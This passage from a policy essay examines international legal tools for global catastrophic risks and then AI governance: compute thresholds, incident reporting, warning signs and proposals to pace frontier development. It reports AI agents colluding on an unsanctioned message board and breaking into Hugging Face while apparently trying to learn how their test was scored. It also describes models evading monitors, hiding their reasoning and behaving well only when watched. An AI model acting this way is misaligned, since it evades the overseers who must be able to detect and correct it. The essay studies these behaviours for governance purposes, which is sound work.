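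These replies defend the opinion's legal merits better than they answer the prediction about behaviour. A government may agree that its words should have consequences and choose weaker words for that reason. The milder General Assembly resolution fits Bodansky and Biniaz's prediction, but it is weak evidence because large emitters were weakening climate texts long before 2025. Negotiators can also respond by being clearer. If they want to test a reporting format or warning level without creating a legal duty, they can say so in the decision and set a date for deciding whether to make the format or level binding.

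## Proposals to make anticipation central to international law

Treaties mostly use anticipatory tools to supplement rules on other subjects, such as trade, fishing or reactor safety. Sergey Sayapin, a law professor at KIMEP University in Kazakhstan, argued in three essays in 2026 that these tools should be central to international law. Other writers have designed whole treaties around them. Governments are also negotiating a treaty that would require its members to reduce risks before disasters happen.

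### Sayapin's diagnosis

Sayapin's *International Law for a Fragile World* begins with how lawyers assign responsibility. They look for an act that broke a rule, a state that committed it, and a fairly direct link between the act and the harm. Global risks often have none of these, because they arise when many lawful acts combine in a system that nobody controls. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks lawfully took on more and more debt, and the danger came from the connections between them. Forbidding particular acts or punishing them more harshly would not address the source of such a danger. States have tools for anticipating risks, but Sayapin says states treat these as "technical supplements" and let sovereignty and consent limit them.

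Research on catastrophic risk gives this some support. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) suggest that when a complex system collapses, its vulnerabilities may matter more than the event that set off the collapse. For example, a country with no food reserves is in danger from volcanic dust, crop disease or nuclear war, and a law that addressed only one of these would not reduce the food shortages caused by the other two.

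But prohibition can be effective against cumulative harm. No single factory's CFCs damaged the ozone layer much, and making them was generally legal until the Montreal Protocol limited it. States needed an agreed limit and a way to tighten it, and ordinary treaty law can provide both. The 2025 climate opinion also narrows the gap that Sayapin describes, because the duty to prevent covers cumulative effects and a state can breach it before harm occurs. Some of the emissions policies that Sayapin calls lawful may therefore have breached that duty.

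Sayapin also says that the central challenge is "not enforcement but orientation", but the record is less clear. The International Health Regulations were designed to look ahead, and in January 2020 they produced an alarm that many governments ignored for weeks. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in clear breach of a treaty. The diagnosis fits dangers that build up through ordinary business better than cases where a government knew about the danger or the rule and went ahead anyway.

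### The remedies in three cases

In the second essay, Sayapin prefers gradual change within existing treaties to a single new one. The third essay is more specific and proposes turning due diligence into "a duty of organised vigilance", under which states keep up permanent institutions to find and reduce risks throughout a technology's life. Sayapin wants compulsory assessments before anyone uses high-impact AI systems, legal biosafety rules for advanced genetic research, and enforceable resilience standards for digital infrastructure. States would have to share information and jointly oversee the most dangerous work. Certain technologies would need "collective constraint independent of unilateral consent".

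The essays do not specify what these duties would require of a particular government, but three of their examples can be used to test the duties.

The first case is China before COVID-19. Sayapin says that dense cities, global travel, industrial farming and weak health systems made a pandemic likely. A duty to manage all of these would be too vague, but a narrower duty could have been specific. After SARS, China knew that markets selling live wild animals could spread new diseases, yet traders were still selling such animals in Wuhan in 2019. Continuous risk management would have required the government to inspect those markets and the city's virus laboratories, and to publish its findings. Scientists still disagree about where the pandemic began, which would probably defeat a claim for compensation. However, a claim that China had neglected either risk would not depend on the pandemic's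 origin.

The second is NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017 and cost companies billions of dollars. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military. If they were right, Russia attacked deliberately, and a duty of vigilance adds little against a state that wants to cause the damage. The duty would have more effect on other countries. Denmark, for example, might have had to make sure that the shipping company Maersk, one of the main victims, kept its software up to date. The duty would be awkward for the United States, because the attackers used a hacking tool that its National Security Agency had developed and lost. The agency had reportedly known about the underlying flaw in Windows for years before telling Microsoft. A serious duty to reduce systemic risk would have required it to disclose the flaw much sooner, and it is hard to imagine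 an American government accepting that.

The last is a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a whole wild population. Researchers hope to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In Burkina Faso, a project called Target Malaria released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive in 2019 and 2025, until the government stopped the project in August 2025. Customary law would already require a later government to carry out an assessment before releasing gene-drive mosquitoes that might cause significant harm in any of the country's six neighbours. Sayapin's version would add monitoring, with the neighbours taking part, for as long as the gene kept spreading.

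A limit "independent of unilateral consent" could mean two things here, and Sayapin does not choose between them. It could mean that Burkina Faso needs its neighbours' agreement, so any one of them could block a measure that might save thousands of children a year. Or it could mean that an international body decides by majority. That body could stop Burkina Faso, but it could also approve a release that Mali opposed.

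Sayapin cites the 2025 climate opinion in support, reading it to say that some duties derive "not only from consent but from the nature of the risk itself". The Court did not go that far. It relied on treaties and on customary law, which still depends on general acceptance by states. The opinion therefore supports holding an individual state to a widely accepted duty. It gives much less support to a limit on gene drives, because states have accepted very little on that subject.

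### Wilson's and Kohler's treaties

Grant Wilson's 2013 proposal is much more concrete. It would cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, and the parties could add other technologies later. Wilson thinks the climate convention's weak version of precaution is not enough. He considers the treaty on trade in endangered species a better model because it requires parties to act in a species' best interest when they are unsure about its status.

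Under Wilson's treaty, a body of experts would decide when there were "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk was unacceptable. Every party would then have to regulate the technology, or ban it until researchers knew more, and its developers would have to rebut the concern to continue. If no amount of research could give a probability, the experts could still order inexpensive measures against the worst case, or ban an activity until the possible damage was known to be less than catastrophic. For example, they could ban the synthesis of certain deadly viruses until experts had shown that a vaccine would contain an escape.

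The expert body would resemble the US Environmental Protection Agency, with power to issue permits, demand impact statements and punish violators even if they had caused no harm. The most dangerous laboratories would have to register internationally and open their records to inspectors. Wilson also wants either national "science courts", which would have to consider minority scientific opinions, or an international court where citizens could bring cases. Either would have given critics of the Large Hadron Collider a hearing on the physics.

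States could overrule the experts, or amend the treaty for everyone, by a simple or two-thirds majority. Wilson cites the ozone treaty's adjustments as a precedent, but those cannot add a new chemical, whereas the parties to Wilson's treaty could vote to regulate an entire new technology. The choice of majority matters because, with 190 parties, a two-thirds vote to overrule the experts would take 127 governments, so 64 could keep a ban in place that the other 126 wanted to lift.

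A few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the founder of the Regulatory Institute made a stronger proposal in *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks* (Kohler, 2020). A qualified majority of experts or state representatives could declare a threat to human survival "urgent" if the cost of dealing with it was rising fast or it was about to become unmanageable. Each party would have to counter the risk on its own territory and ask for help if it could not cope. If a party refused to act, the others could use any necessary lawful means to compel it.

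Kohler admits that the last two duties conflict with how international agreements now work, and so proposes a measure that could come first. Whenever states revised a treaty, they would insert a clause letting them suspend their obligations to a party that failed to act against an urgent existential risk. Parties that rejected the clause would be left out of a replacement treaty. A single major power could spread the clause by insisting on it in its own agreements.

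This clause extends the approach of the ozone treaty's trade ban to every kind of cooperation. It might well persuade a stubborn government to act, but it would be much worse for a weak one. If a virus far deadlier than Ebola appeared in Ituri, the Congolese government would lack money, staff and control of the territory, and suspending trade or aid agreements would make all three problems worse. The threat of such penalties would also give the next country another reason to hide an outbreak. If one major power had spread the clause, that power would have a large say in who had "failed to act" while facing little pressure itself.

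### Proposals for the United Nations

An easier option is to use the existing UN. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN's digital library and found 97 mentions of existential risks, 67 of them about nuclear war. (This is the public health researcher Nick Wilson, not Grant Wilson.) They concluded that the UN was paying too little attention to the other threats. A count of mentions measures discussion rather than action, and the two can differ, as they have on nuclear war, but officials are unlikely to prepare for a danger they never discuss.

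The UN has discussed such dangers more since then. In 2023 its disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council published a briefing note on hazards that could be catastrophic or existential. That year Secretary-General António Guterres also asked for standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" of governments and agencies whenever a shock was severe and widespread enough. Such a shock would have triggered only a meeting. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments merely asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within existing authorities.

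### The disaster treaty

Governments have made the most progress on disasters, a subject they began discussing after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. Article 9 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016) would require each state to "reduce the risk of disasters by taking appropriate measures". These include risk assessments, collecting and sharing information about risks and past losses, and early-warning systems. The draft covers natural and human-made disasters, including slow ones such as sea-level rise, but not political or economic crises.

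The Commission faced Sayapin's question of whether to regulate events or systems when it defined a disaster. Aid organisations tend to see a disaster as the breakdown of a society after an earthquake or flood. The Commission considered that view but defined a disaster as the event itself, because a legal text needed a more precise definition. Aronsson-Storrier argues instead, in *Beyond early warning systems*, that societies largely produce disasters and that lawyers should examine how they do so. That view is probably better science, but a court can establish that a flood occurred far more easily than that a society was fragile.

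The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, shows how far Article 9 would go in addressing a global catastrophe. Haze from the volcano cooled the climate and ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following year. Article 9 would clearly require Indonesia to monitor the volcano and warn people nearby. Germany would also have to reduce the risk of disasters, which could include assessing its food supply and storing grain. But the word "appropriate" leaves the amount of grain to the German government. Article 9 also does not say which risks to assess, so Germany could argue that publishing excellent flood maps was enough to comply.

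The draft also focuses on protecting people on a state's own territory. It would do little to stop a government from endangering everyone else, and foreign help would still need the affected country's consent.

In October 2024 governments were still divided over whether they wanted a treaty or just guidelines, as the United Nations' *As Debate Concludes, Sixth Committee Speakers Still Divided on Framework* reported. That December the General Assembly decided to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2027. Governments had sent in 45 submissions by June 2026, according to the Platform on Disaster Displacement's *Treaty on the Protection of Persons in the Event of Disasters* (2026). Sovereignty was a recurring theme in the April talks. The negotiating text combines the 2016 articles with governments' proposed amendments, so most choices are still open. The United Nations has scheduled the conference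 for 25 January to 12 February 2027 in Manila, with two more weeks in August if necessary.

China has welcomed the plan for a universal legal framework. The United States objected to an earlier draft because it seemed to create new legal "rights" and "duties". In October 2025 an American delegate said the country would provide disaster aid when this "aligns with our national interest". The United Nations' *Proposals for amendments* shows that the United States sent in its own proposals only after the preparatory committee's meeting, which was due in late summer 2026. The General Assembly has stressed the importance of consensus, which will help any government that wants softer duties. Walter Kaelin, an envoy for the Platform on Disaster Displacement, already considers the 2016 draft very general.

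### One general treaty or several

| | Wilson's treaty | Kohler's agreement | Disaster treaty (2016 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, with others added later | Any urgent threat to human survival | Natural and human-made disasters |
| Institution | Expert regulator and courts | Panel of experts or state representatives | None |
| Binding force | Binding, even on parties that are outvoted | Binding, and other parties may compel a state to act | Binding on states that join, but outside help needs consent |
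| Trigger | Reasonable grounds for concern | A qualified majority declares the risk urgent | None, because the duty to reduce risk always applies |

The main argument for a general treaty is that nobody knows where the next danger will come from. If states have to negotiate a new treaty for each technology, an industry may become established before they finish. Wilson adds that technologies are merging. If an AI system designed an organism, for instance, members of separate treaties would argue over which one applied. Existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention would need radical changes to serve this purpose.

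The case for separate treaties is mostly practical. A panel able to judge both asteroids and viruses would have to be enormous or hire the same specialists that separate treaties use. States can also agree on narrow treaties quickly. They concluded the one on notifying nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. The International Law Commission took up the broader subject of disasters in 2007, so a treaty on it will have taken 20 years even if governments meet their deadline. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of narrow treaties, because Chernobyl had just frightened everyone. Narrow talks can also fail. Those on autonomous weapons have reached a dead end, as Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

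It would also be hard to find an institution to host a general treaty on technology. Wilson and Baum (2013) reviewed the candidates in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*. Only governments and certain UN bodies can put an item on the General Assembly's agenda. The WHO deals with health, so AI and geoengineering fall outside its mandate, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, usually prefers non-binding texts. Wilson and Baum suggested a new body modelled on the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which includes both governments and campaign groups and drafted the endangered species treaty. They expected that it would take relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe to persuade states.

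Dividing the work by function seems more promising than choosing one model for everything. Food reserves, backup communications and a body that looks for new dangers are useful whatever happens, so a general treaty could require them. Inspections and numerical triggers depend on the details of each hazard, so they belong in separate treaties. This would fit Sayapin's gradual approach, and the disaster treaty could supply part of the general half. However, states would notice and study an unforeseen technology but could not restrain it until they had negotiated again.

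### Who would hold the power

A body that could stop research anywhere in the world would be very powerful. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that treating more and more activities as threats to humanity could lead to worldwide surveillance and policing of people who have done nothing yet. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, think the study of existential risk has relied on too narrow a set of ideas. They note that much of its money has come from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which had granted $196 million for work on risks from AI by December 2021. Choosing experts from every continent would not by itself give a regulator a wide range of views if it drew them from this field.

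Sayapin replies that governing risk is a moral and political task and denies wanting to replace law with technical expertise. Wilson's treaty has some safeguards, including seats for civil society, public comment before non-urgent decisions, and the power of states to overrule the regulator. But its experts would still decide both how dangerous a technology is and, in effect, how much danger the world should accept. Scientists have no special authority on the second question, so a treaty should leave it to governments, even though they will sometimes get it wrong.

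Some critics doubt that states would create such a body. The R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank, calls a global regulatory authority for AI and robotics "both unwise and unlikely to work", and prefers continuous communication among governments, developers and professional bodies. Such communication would be easier to arrange but would rely on the good will of the people a treaty is meant to restrain.

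### Costs and evidence

Wilson and Baum point out that some developing countries lack the resources to administer more treaties. Under Wilson's plan, each government would have to inspect laboratories, enforce security standards and pay for significant damage if it had failed to regulate properly. Burkina Faso would find that much harder than Germany. In response, Sayapin argues that richer states should pay for adaptation and share risks, for example through regional insurance schemes, as an obligation rather than as charity. The ozone fund shows that this can work, but the total cost in that case was modest.

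New treaties may not change what states do. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what states had intended. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results. This is a problem for Sayapin, who plays down enforcement, and gives some support to Kohler. These findings are averages, though, and the Montreal Protocol shows that an environmental treaty can do very well.

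Sayapin wants to judge international law by whether it reduces foreseeable harm and keeps the world from crossing catastrophic thresholds, but it would be hard to tell whether an anticipatory treaty had worked. If a treaty halved the annual risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of avoiding one for 20 years would rise from 67% to 82%, so 20 years without a catastrophe would be likely with or without the treaty. Governments would have to judge the treaty by things they can observe sooner, such as whether laboratories pass surprise inspections and whether a test alarm reaches the people who need to act on it.

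## Applying the tools to advanced AI

Advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe in two main ways. People could lose control of a system, so that it acted against their wishes and nobody could correct it or switch it off. Or someone could misuse a system, for example to design a pandemic virus or shut down power grids. No treaty deals directly with either danger. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

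### Do states already have a duty to regulate?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They reason that the threat is serious and irreversible, so states may not use scientific disagreement about it as a reason to wait. In their view, the precautionary principle applies outside environmental law and can require action as well as justify it. They also argue that the right to life gives every state a positive duty to regulate.

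The evidence of a threat is better now than when they wrote. They relied largely on expert opinion, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. Critics could easily dismiss opinions about something nobody had seen. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, called the threats behind a proposed California law "speculative fiction". But international judges require only plausible indications of a risk, and AI systems have since escaped limits that their developers set, as the Hugging Face case below shows.

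The weakest premise is that precaution applies outside environmental law. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the exception in the WTO's food safety agreement, and European Union judgments that extend precaution to health and consumer safety. The treaties bind only their parties, the WTO exception permits caution without requiring it, and the judgments apply only within the EU. Their footnotes also cite contrary authorities, including the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who thinks that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues reply that environmental law began as a way of protecting people. That is a good reason for states to extend precaution to AI, but it does not show that they have.

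Precaution can create a duty in some settings. Druzin and colleagues cite the 2011 seabed opinion and *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public. The International Court of Justice strengthened this premise in its climate opinion, issued after their article, by treating ignoring plausible risks as a failure of diligence. But a state must first have a duty that requires diligence, and for AI that duty would have to come from outside environmental law.

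The right to life could require states to act on warnings about advanced AI. The UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights says that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths from a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip, because experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. The case is a limited precedent for AI because the danger of methane was already well understood and the court ruled only after people had died.

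The covenant also binds the two leading AI powers unevenly. China signed it in 1998 but never ratified it. The United States is a party but maintains that it owes duties under the covenant only to people on its own territory. That limit matters less for human extinction than for most cross-border harm, because a government that allowed human extinction would also have failed to protect the people on its own territory.

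The argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* is not settled law, though a court could adopt it. Even then, the duty to "regulate" would leave most of the choices to governments. The United States, for example, might say that state laws and its agreements with companies were enough to meet the duty.

### Assessment and reporting laws

The most detailed duties are in the EU AI Act and two American state laws. All three use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models need special attention. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The American thresholds are ten times as high. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show it complies with the Act.

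| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Main assessment duty | Evaluate the model and report on its risks by the time of release | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Publish a safety framework |
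| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A company must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the EU threshold. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Under the code of practice, the company reports a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten days.

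These duties are weaker than an ordinary environmental impact assessment in that none of the three laws requires a government to approve a powerful model before its release. A factory usually needs a permit, so its assessment comes before a regulator's decision. An AI company writes the assessment and decides for itself whether to release the model, though the Commission can later restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. No law requires the company's government to consult other countries.

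Assessing a model at release may also be too late. A company can use a new model internally for months, writing software for the company, before selling access to it, and a loss of control could begin during that time. The Californian law partly covers this by requiring the largest developers to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. The EU Act mainly concerns models on the European market and excludes military uses.

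### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

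OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in under the Californian law. Most incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in qualified. The EU code clearly covers serious cyberattacks, but it is less clear whether it applies if the model involved is not yet on the European market.

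No treaty required the United States to tell other countries about the incident. Whether a treaty would have required this depends on its threshold for notification. Under a rule modelled on the 1986 nuclear convention, the American government would have asked whether the incident could significantly affect safety in another state. It could have answered no, since the agents were seeking information about a test and nobody was hurt.

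The four questions in the International Health Regulations would have given a different result. A joint attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company was plainly unusual. There was also a risk of international spread, because developers in many countries download models from Hugging Face, and at first nobody could be sure that the agents hadn't tampered with those models. Two yes answers would have been enough to require the government to send a notification within 24 hours of its assessment.

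The first notice could have been short, covering when the break-in happened, whether the agents were still running, whether any copies had got out, and which files other countries should check. It would not have needed to explain the agents' methods, which could help an attacker. Details could have followed as investigators found them, since METR's account did not appear until August.

This would have worked only if OpenAI had told the US government promptly. A 24-hour international deadline is of little use if the company has 15 days to tell its own government. The domestic deadline has to be shorter than the international one, and it should cover near misses as well as injuries. An outside victim such as Hugging Face can report an attack, but if an agent misbehaves on its developer's own computers, people outside the company might not find out. A treaty would therefore need protected channels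 for employees to report such incidents, like those suggested earlier for laboratory workers.

The United States and China have since taken a small step towards such a system. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) say only that the channel will exist. They do not define an incident or set a deadline, so each government can decide for itself when to use the channel. Because the channel is bilateral, it also would not warn anyone else.

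### Choosing warning signs

Warnings triggered by an accident may come too late, so Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone's *Artificial Canaries* (2021) proposes a way to choose earlier signs. Organisers pick the future event they want to be warned about and ask a varied group of experts which advances would have to come first. The experts then draw a diagram with an arrow from each advance to the ones it makes possible. The best warning signs are early advances with many arrows leading out of them, because one such advance may open several routes to the event.

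Suppose the event is an AI system escaping its developer's control. The experts might list the ability to earn money, which would let the system rent computers. They might also list the ability to recognise a test, which could let the system hide dangerous skills from evaluators, behave well only when watched, and mislead the people who decide whether to release it. Recognising tests is the better warning sign because it enables three further behaviours rather than one.

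The method depends on the experts' theory of how AI will develop. If they all expect one route and progress takes another, the warning sign may never appear. Drawing the diagram in public would at least let outsiders see and challenge that assumption. Cremer and Whittlestone also wanted the warnings to give the public, as well as officials, time to influence the technology.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could choose and monitor such signs. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel publishes an annual summary of the evidence, but under its mandate it cannot cover military AI or tell governments what to do. No UN official can declare an AI emergency the way the WHO Director-General can declare a health emergency. An annual report is also slow for a technology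 that can change substantially in a few months.

Measuring the warning signs is getting harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for bad intentions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when told to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent ones more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

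A clean test result is therefore becoming weaker evidence of safety, and could mislead people as the negative Ebola tests in Ituri did. A warning system for AI should treat a loss of visibility as a warning, even if nobody has caught the model doing anything wrong.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty, summarised in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, would link such findings to a response. Models above a compute threshold would undergo audits during development. Government safety institutes, such as Britain's, would run tests with access to a model's inner workings, or at least more access than ordinary users have. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk of loss of control or misuse, member states would have to pause the model's development.

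The treaty would also require audits of each developer's security and management. Companies that rent out computing power would report how much each customer used. States could look for secret projects by monitoring trade in AI chips, searching for data centres that use a lot of electricity, and inspecting sites. The treaty would ideally cover military models. The organisation says the treaty would have to include the United States and China to be effective.

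The summary does not make clear whether development must pause when tests are inconclusive. It says that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it requires a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If models keep becoming harder to monitor, inconclusive results will be the most common, so the treaty should specify whether development can continue while the institutes remain undecided. The krill fishery's rule, under which fishing stops until the parties agree, would favour a pause.

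If a test result is inconclusive, the treaty could bar the developer from releasing the model, or using it to build a stronger one, until the institutes have done better tests. It should probably not stop all work on the model indefinitely. The treaty would also need a rule for disagreements between institutes. If any one institute could order a pause, governments might use that power against foreign competitors, but requiring unanimity would let each government protect its own companies from a pause.

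### How much compute is dangerous?

The treaty's audits would start only when a model crossed the compute threshold, and recent evidence suggests this is a poor trigger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

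Those models therefore fall below the American thresholds, though the Californian law requires companies to include later training in the total. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be at nine times the EU threshold but would not count as a "frontier model" in California, so its developer would not have to publish a safety report for it there. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk if the model's abilities justify this.

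As training methods improve, reaching the same ability takes less compute. Suppose it takes a third as much each year. A dangerous skill that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the first year would take 10²⁶ in the second and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in the third. By then a company could develop the skill while staying well below the American thresholds.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, calls Kaplan's figures bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored groups of computers might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply there points out that Kaplan wrote about most Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Both are right. The largest training runs are still a sensible place to look first, but a threshold that once caught every leading model now misses some of them.

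Simply lowering the threshold would add to regulators' workload. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly concludes that regulators must either cope with many more models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep the workload manageable but miss more of the efficient models that Kaplan describes. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring only a short, cheap test at a low threshold and reserving full audits for models that perform alarmingly well.

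OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another trigger in November 2026, based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower for models that predict better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

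Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity's annual decline rose from about 2% to about 14%. A limit on compute could have missed that change.

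The measure has problems of its own. OpenAI tested its models on its private code, so other companies cannot easily compare their results. Kaplan notes that perplexity ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write software. A company could therefore stop the first stage at the agreed limit and keep making the model more capable in the second. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure, for example by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so did badly at predicting ordinary text. They still think a limit on perplexity would be useful alongside other measures.

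Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that companies use for research to make AI more capable. Companies would disclose this share, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They consider a year too short to prevent disaster unless governments use it to agree on something more durable. Auditors would also have to separate capability research from safety research, even though much work is both.

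A treaty would do better to combine thresholds for compute, perplexity and performance on dangerous tasks, because no single one is adequate. Crossing any of them could trigger an audit, and a pause would depend on what the audit found. An institute should also be able to revise the thresholds quickly, without waiting for every state to ratify the change.

### What companies and governments support

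Support for slowing AI development grew quickly in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that policymakers' reactions were more mixed.

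The American government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an accord can establish good habits, but a company under commercial pressure can abandon it.

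In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined binding legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

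The waiting period would matter most if AI development became very fast. If a company needed 90 days to build each new generation, a 90-day wait would cut output from about four generations a year to two. If AI systems reduced that time to ten days, the same wait would cut output from more than 36 generations a year to fewer than four. But the rule would need a clear definition of a "much stronger" model, or companies could avoid it by advancing in many small steps.

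Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company might want a rule that slowed its rivals, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. Karpf shares some of this suspicion, noting that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. However, Karpf concludes that society should stop trusting companies to regulate themselves, which is an argument for stronger public rules.

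A proposal can be good even if it serves the interests of the company making it. The ozone treaty became easier to tighten once the chemical industry had substitutes to sell. The practical safeguard is to let public bodies choose the thresholds and evaluators, and to apply the strictest rules only to the most capable models, so that the leading companies bear most of the burden. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a different objection, that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that claim is wrong, slowing down may not be enough.

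States are still far from agreeing to an international limit. China has favoured new international institutions for AI since at least July 2025, when it proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, but it has not agreed to limit its own companies' training. The September agreement between the United States and China provides for talks and an incident channel. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. China may see little reason to accept limits from a country that is also trying to keep it behind in AI.

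The two governments could start with incident reports and shared tests, which would reveal less than inspections and require neither side to slow down. A limit on training would need much stronger verification, which gets harder as dangerous models need less compute. Inspectors can find a huge data centre by its electricity use, but a smaller one looks much like any other. Governments that want to rely on counting chips and monitoring power supplies therefore have a reason to agree soon.
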